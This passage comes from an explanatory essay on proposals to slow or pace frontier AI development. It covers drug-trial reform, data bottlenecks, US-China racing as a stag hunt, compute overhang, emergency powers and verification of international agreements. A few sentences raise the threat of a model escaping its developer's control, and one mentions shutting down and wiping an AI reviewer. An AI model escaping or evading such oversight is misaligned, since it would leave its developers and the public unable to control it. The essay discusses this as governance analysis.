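Amodei asks agencies to decide now what evidence would let AI replace particular steps, so that they don't keep requiring unnecessary tests for years after a better method exists. AI might predict how a drug moves through the body, whether it is toxic and what dose to use, which could reduce animal testing and the number of doses in a trial. It might also use existing data to estimate how patients would have fared without the drug, creating a synthetic control group so that a trial needs fewer volunteers. Amodei also wants better surrogates, particularly for ageing and brain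 diseases, and more flexible routes for drugs that work unexpectedly well.

The main drug-safety objection is that a prediction isn't evidence that a drug helps patients. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, propose that every required test should resolve a specified uncertainty. For a near-copy of an existing biological drug, chemical analysis may resolve nearly all the uncertainty, so another trial in patients would add little. But if a drug attacks Alzheimer's disease in a completely new way, only a trial in patients can show whether they improve. Epstein and Niazi would also require companies to disclose an AI model's training data and known failures, test its predictions against patients' outcomes, and keep monitoring drugs after approval.

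Both sides would drop a test once a quicker method could provide the same information, but they disagree about how soon AI will be able to provide it. Agencies could find out by having companies register an AI's predictions before each trial begins. If its predictions of toxicity proved right in several hundred trials, regulators would have good grounds for dropping some animal tests. Checking predictions of ten-year outcomes would take ten years, unless agencies could use old trials whose results the AI had never seen.

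### Longer trials as a brake on AI

Suppose Congress, worried about AI, added two years to every Phase III trial. The rule would be easy to enforce because a company can't openly sell a medicine without approval. But AI models don't go through clinical trials, so AI companies would keep running experiments and training new models at the same speed. The software feedback loop would be unaffected, except that AI companies might lose some revenue from drug companies that had less use for AI.

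Patients would bear nearly all the harm from a delay. If a medicine would save 10,000 lives a year, a two-year delay means 20,000 deaths it would have prevented. Some medicines would never reach a trial. Teslo cites an estimate that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment in research by 7 to 23%, so a longer wait would presumably reduce it.

Longer trials would also delay a vaccine against a dangerous virus designed with AI, without restraining the person who designed it, because an attacker doesn't need the FDA's approval. Amodei says faster approvals may help with biodefence, so a government that fears AI has a reason to make trials shorter.

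## Whether existing delays are enough, and what rivals would do to a new one

Clinical trials, factory schedules and slow offices already delay much of what AI could change. A government may not need to add another delay if these last long enough. Otherwise, it has to consider how a new one could go wrong.

### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect the slowness with which people and organisations change to limit how fast AI transforms society more than the models' abilities do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor grouped AI with electricity and the internet and argued against treating it like a new species.

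Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every existing delay. They object to people who point out that clinical trials take years but don't ask whether drug testing could be faster. They value institutions as a source of stability but think those institutions need serious reform.

They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on open-ended tasks and on the easily checked tasks used in most tests of its research ability. When AI agents attempted open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. That result applies only to the agents tested, and the group plans to repeat the exercise regularly with newer models.

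### Learning jobs that nobody has recorded

A model needs examples to learn from, but nobody has recorded most of what skilled people do at work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) reports an argument by Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, that this shortage of examples will slow AI research itself. Researchers need many skills, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running huge clusters of chips. Much of the knowledge behind these skills exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done yet.

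If every employee at TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed suspects that AI developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. These delays could add several years.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for AI developers. He already sees a shortage of expertise. Tasks that teach a model to resist malicious instructions have to come from people who are good at attacking models, and few people have that skill. McIntyre says a company that tries to go too quickly will "just produce slop".

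In a reply published by Forethought, Davidson argues that AI researchers inside a data centre will first invent a way to learn from as few examples as a person needs, so AI won't need millions of examples of every job. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Companies could collect that much data about other jobs in a few months, and the data could be as messy as the experience people learn from. Davidson expects a method invented for digital tasks to work elsewhere too, because learning methods carry over between subjects much better than trained models do. For example, AlphaZero used the same method to master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess is bad at Go.

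Davidson accepts that data problems would also slow AI research. Today's models learned about their own design, the transformer, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs written by people. If AI invents a replacement, that material won't exist, and AI will have to write it. AI will also have to produce better training examples than any human expert could supply. But Davidson expects these problems to lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If successive steps would take 8 months, 4, 2 and so on without these problems, the whole series would take just under 16 months. If each step takes 50% longer, the series takes just under 24 months, and every step is still half as long as the one before.

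Davidson also concedes, more damagingly, that some improvements in algorithms work better in bigger training runs, which need more chips. If software progress would be only half as fast without bigger runs, each doubling of research effort would produce half as many doublings of software performance as past data suggest. Davidson thinks this could very plausibly stop the acceleration.

Davidson and Reed disagree less about the period before AI matches human AI researchers. Davidson has studied that period less closely, but thinks data shortages are plausible then because there are few records of how researchers pick good problems. Both could therefore be right, Reed about a late start and Davidson about what follows.

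Even so, a government shouldn't rely on this delay. AI companies own the workplace they most need to record, and they already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a prominent sceptic, has also changed his mind. Transformer quotes him as suspecting that AI would need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

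### Slow effects and slow improvement

Most of the delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe limit AI's effects on the world, not its rate of improvement. A hospital that takes three years to adopt a new model delays the next one only by paying its developer less in the meantime. Both sides of the data argument mostly agree that the world will change more slowly than AI. An AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing, but developers would keep releasing new models during that time.

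Slow institutions give people time to adjust. Employers, for example, have to reorganise before they can replace most of their staff. But slow institutions offer little protection against a model that helps an attacker or escapes its developer's control, and they can make such dangers worse because defenders work in slow institutions too. Leicht points out that cyberdefenders may still be struggling to deal with Anthropic's Mythos model when somebody publishes an equally strong one for anyone to download, and that legislators can't keep up if new generations of models arrive faster than they can pass a bill.

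An AI company can use its newest model to build the next one without waiting for other organisations to change. Someone can therefore agree with Kapoor and colleagues that hospitals and schools will adopt AI slowly and still want to slow AI research.

### Rivals may catch up

If the United States slows its AI companies and Chinese companies continue at their old speed, the Chinese companies will eventually take the lead. If they are also less careful, or their government would use AI more oppressively, the American delay leaves the world in more danger than before. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, raised this objection days after Amodei's first essay on pacing.

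The AI Futures Project disputes that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that American companies discovered, so an American slowdown would leave them less to learn from. The group estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely.

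Those figures imply that without new American work to copy, Chinese developers would advance at roughly half their present pace. If so, slowing American developers to about half speed, as a 15% cap on research compute might, would barely reduce their lead. In practice the lead would probably shrink somewhat, because American companies would still be producing work to copy. The estimate of a year is also the group's judgement rather than a measurement.

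Poor security strengthens the group's case. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may get it immediately afterwards. If they slowed their research while improving security, they could end up further ahead. The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, though American officials would have to notice in time.

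*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) questions another premise, that each country gains by racing no matter what the other does. In one example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

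Suppose your government values a world it leads at 100, a shared world at 70, a world its rival leads at 40, and extinction at zero. Suppose also that if both countries race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average value of each outcome to your government.

| | Rival races | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Your country races | 33 | 50 |
| Your country goes slowly | 16 | 63 |

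A country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival races or goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the country would do better by racing whatever its rival did. Under Carlsmith's risk estimates, a country would gain by breaking a mutual slowdown only if it valued leading the world more than 1.8 times as highly as sharing the lead.

In a stag hunt, a government that assumes its rival will race can provoke that rival into racing. But Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless. He also criticises safety advocates for being unwilling to admit that some slowdowns could help authoritarian states gain lasting power.

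### Chips and ideas may accumulate

Companies can accumulate chips and unused ideas during a delay and use them all at once when it ends. If a sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years, a delay that ends abruptly could be worse than no delay.

If training stopped while the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, companies could train with about eight times as much effective computing power after one year and about 60 times as much after two. These are upper estimates of the jump. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause reduces research and the compute available for experiments, so the real jump would probably be smaller.

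The AI Futures Project calls such unused chips "dry tinder". It worries about them more under an international agreement, which could last for years or decades, than under a national slowdown of about a year. Its Plan A for an international agreement therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both sides would presumably lose their chips if the agreement collapsed.

Carlsmith prefers limits at every level of capability rather than a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Developers would need approval for each further step. Like the gradual lifting of a cap, this works only while somebody can enforce it. The delay may still end all at once if a new government repeals the limits or a major country leaves the agreement.

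### Emergency powers may outlast the emergency

A slowdown could reduce the danger from AI but increase the danger from the people who control it, because anyone who enforces a delay needs the power to inspect AI companies and stop their work. An official could use the same power to punish a critic, protect a friend or keep the strongest AI for the government. That power might also outlast the slowdown, since governments don't always give up emergency powers when the emergency ends.

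Carlsmith's most prominent worry about slowing AI is that it could concentrate power, mostly at the international level. Within a country, a regulator could approve AI models without owning one, just as the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. There is no neutral regulator between countries, so governments might merge their AI work into one project, or one country might use military superiority to hold back the rest. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to be open about their work and setting dates when their powers expire. An unrestrained race could also concentrate power in a company or a government.

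The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and have the government cap the average estimate at, for example, 1% a month. Companies could then meet the limit by making their AI safer, without necessarily slowing down. But a hostile government could influence the assessors, and nobody could prove that their judgement was biased. A fixed limit on compute is less precise but harder to abuse.

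Companies could avoid giving officials this power by slowing down voluntarily. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can regulate itself, because competition for customers and investors pushes companies to move faster. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

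### Time that nobody uses

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. A delay is therefore justified only if it makes AI safer. If companies and governments do nothing useful with the extra time, people die who might have been saved, and AI is no safer.

Carlsmith judges a delay by how quickly the risk from AI falls during it, following a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Carlsmith assumes that superintelligence would eliminate ordinary deaths and a 0.1% annual risk of other catastrophes that could end civilisation. On these assumptions, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations receive. A year that cut the risk from 20% to 18% would easily qualify, but a year that left the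 risk unchanged would not, even if that risk were 99%. Carlsmith thinks safety research could progress fast enough to justify a delay of at least a few years, but perhaps not decades.

A year's delay might achieve more later than it would now. Davidson would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, because by then AI could massively speed up work on the problems. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof describes "critical windows", when preparation achieves the most but models are not yet seriously dangerous.

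The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, because more capable AI can help with safety research. A fixed percentage cap on research compute adds most of its delay too early. But a government that waits may change its mind, or may recognise the right moment only after more dangerous models exist. The group's members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but they all therefore favour trying moderate limits immediately.

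### What countries would have to check

Under an agreement to slow AI, the United States and China would each want to know how many advanced chips the other has, what it uses them for, and whether it is secretly developing better algorithms.

Satellites can find both missile silos and large data centres, but a silo has only one purpose, while a data centre's chips may be training a model or serving customers. A government can also divide a training project among several buildings. Unlike a missile, a trained model can be copied onto a few disks and carried away.

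Secret research on algorithms is even harder to detect because it needs no distinctive building. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its compute would catch up after log₂(10) × 8 months, or a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the compute could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years.

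Inspectors could rule out such projects only with surveillance that Carlsmith finds very frightening. Tightening compute limits over time, as a regulator could with a national cap, would be less intrusive.

Auditors inside companies can probably enforce a national limit, but a foreign government might tamper with the equipment in its own data centres. The AI Futures Project therefore wants hardware checks, such as taps on data-centre networks, and a way to refit data centres so they can serve customers but not train models. If countries don't prepare these tools, they may have to shut down most of their AI chips at first. Neither tool would find chips that a country hadn't declared, such as those smuggled into China.

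### What the proposed agreements offer

Plan A would make all AI research public. Countries could then check each other's work more easily, and a company would gain less from advancing capabilities because its rivals would see the results. The United States would also give up much of its lead in algorithms.

Any international agreement that lets development continue may risk exposing companies' secrets to rivals. A national regulator can read a company's safety case, the evidence that its next model is safe, without showing it to competitors, but an international regulator would have staff from rival countries. American officials would expect anything they disclosed to reach China, where it could help a secret project. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted review might help, and the AI Futures Project points out that an auditor can shut down an AI reviewer and wipe its memory afterwards.

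A treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 aims only to halt further progress, so nobody would need to review new models. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a halt that offers no way to resume.

Other proposals depend less on trust. In 2024 Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that countries might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Such threats would require no treaty, but Carlsmith considers this approach dangerously unstable, partly because it fails once a country can defend its data centres.

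The AI Futures Project expects that an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades, compared with about a year for an American slowdown alone. Carlsmith is more cautious, and thinks members of a large coalition that limited compute could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He adds that secret improvements in algorithms might make a pause of several decades impossible.

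### Who supports which kind of pacing

More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter in the summer of 2026 asking the government to support an international effort on tools for pacing AI. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who signed, said most signatories Ball knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

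Leicht thinks this vagueness confuses the politics, because opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that their measures wouldn't bring. Leicht therefore distinguishes input limits, which restrict resources such as compute, from safety gates and speed limits.

Input limits can appeal even to people who want more AI products, because companies would then move compute from research to customers. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might do this. David Sacks, a critic of Amodei's November plan, has also favoured using more compute for products and less for research that might become uncontrollable. Input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks companies could evade them fairly easily.

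Safety gates suit people who want models to meet a standard, even if they don't mind how fast AI improves. Speed limits can attract people who oppose detailed safety rules. Leicht also sees a case for pacing that technology enthusiasts could accept. Politicians may come close to nationalising the industry if AI advances too quickly for them to cope, and slower progress might prevent that. Leicht would use all three kinds of pacing in sequence.

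Leicht doubts that fear of China will hold American politicians back for much longer, because the American lead may be large enough for them to act without a Chinese agreement. Leicht argued in an earlier essay that pausing AI would appeal to the radical wings of both parties but not to centrists, according to a critic's summary in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*.

A commenter who defended that essay in the discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argued that such a coalition would find a one-country pause extremely attractive. Verifiable export controls take a long time to set up, and politicians don't need them to satisfy voters who simply dislike AI. The people most able to win a pause may therefore have little interest in the international measures that would stop rivals from exploiting it.
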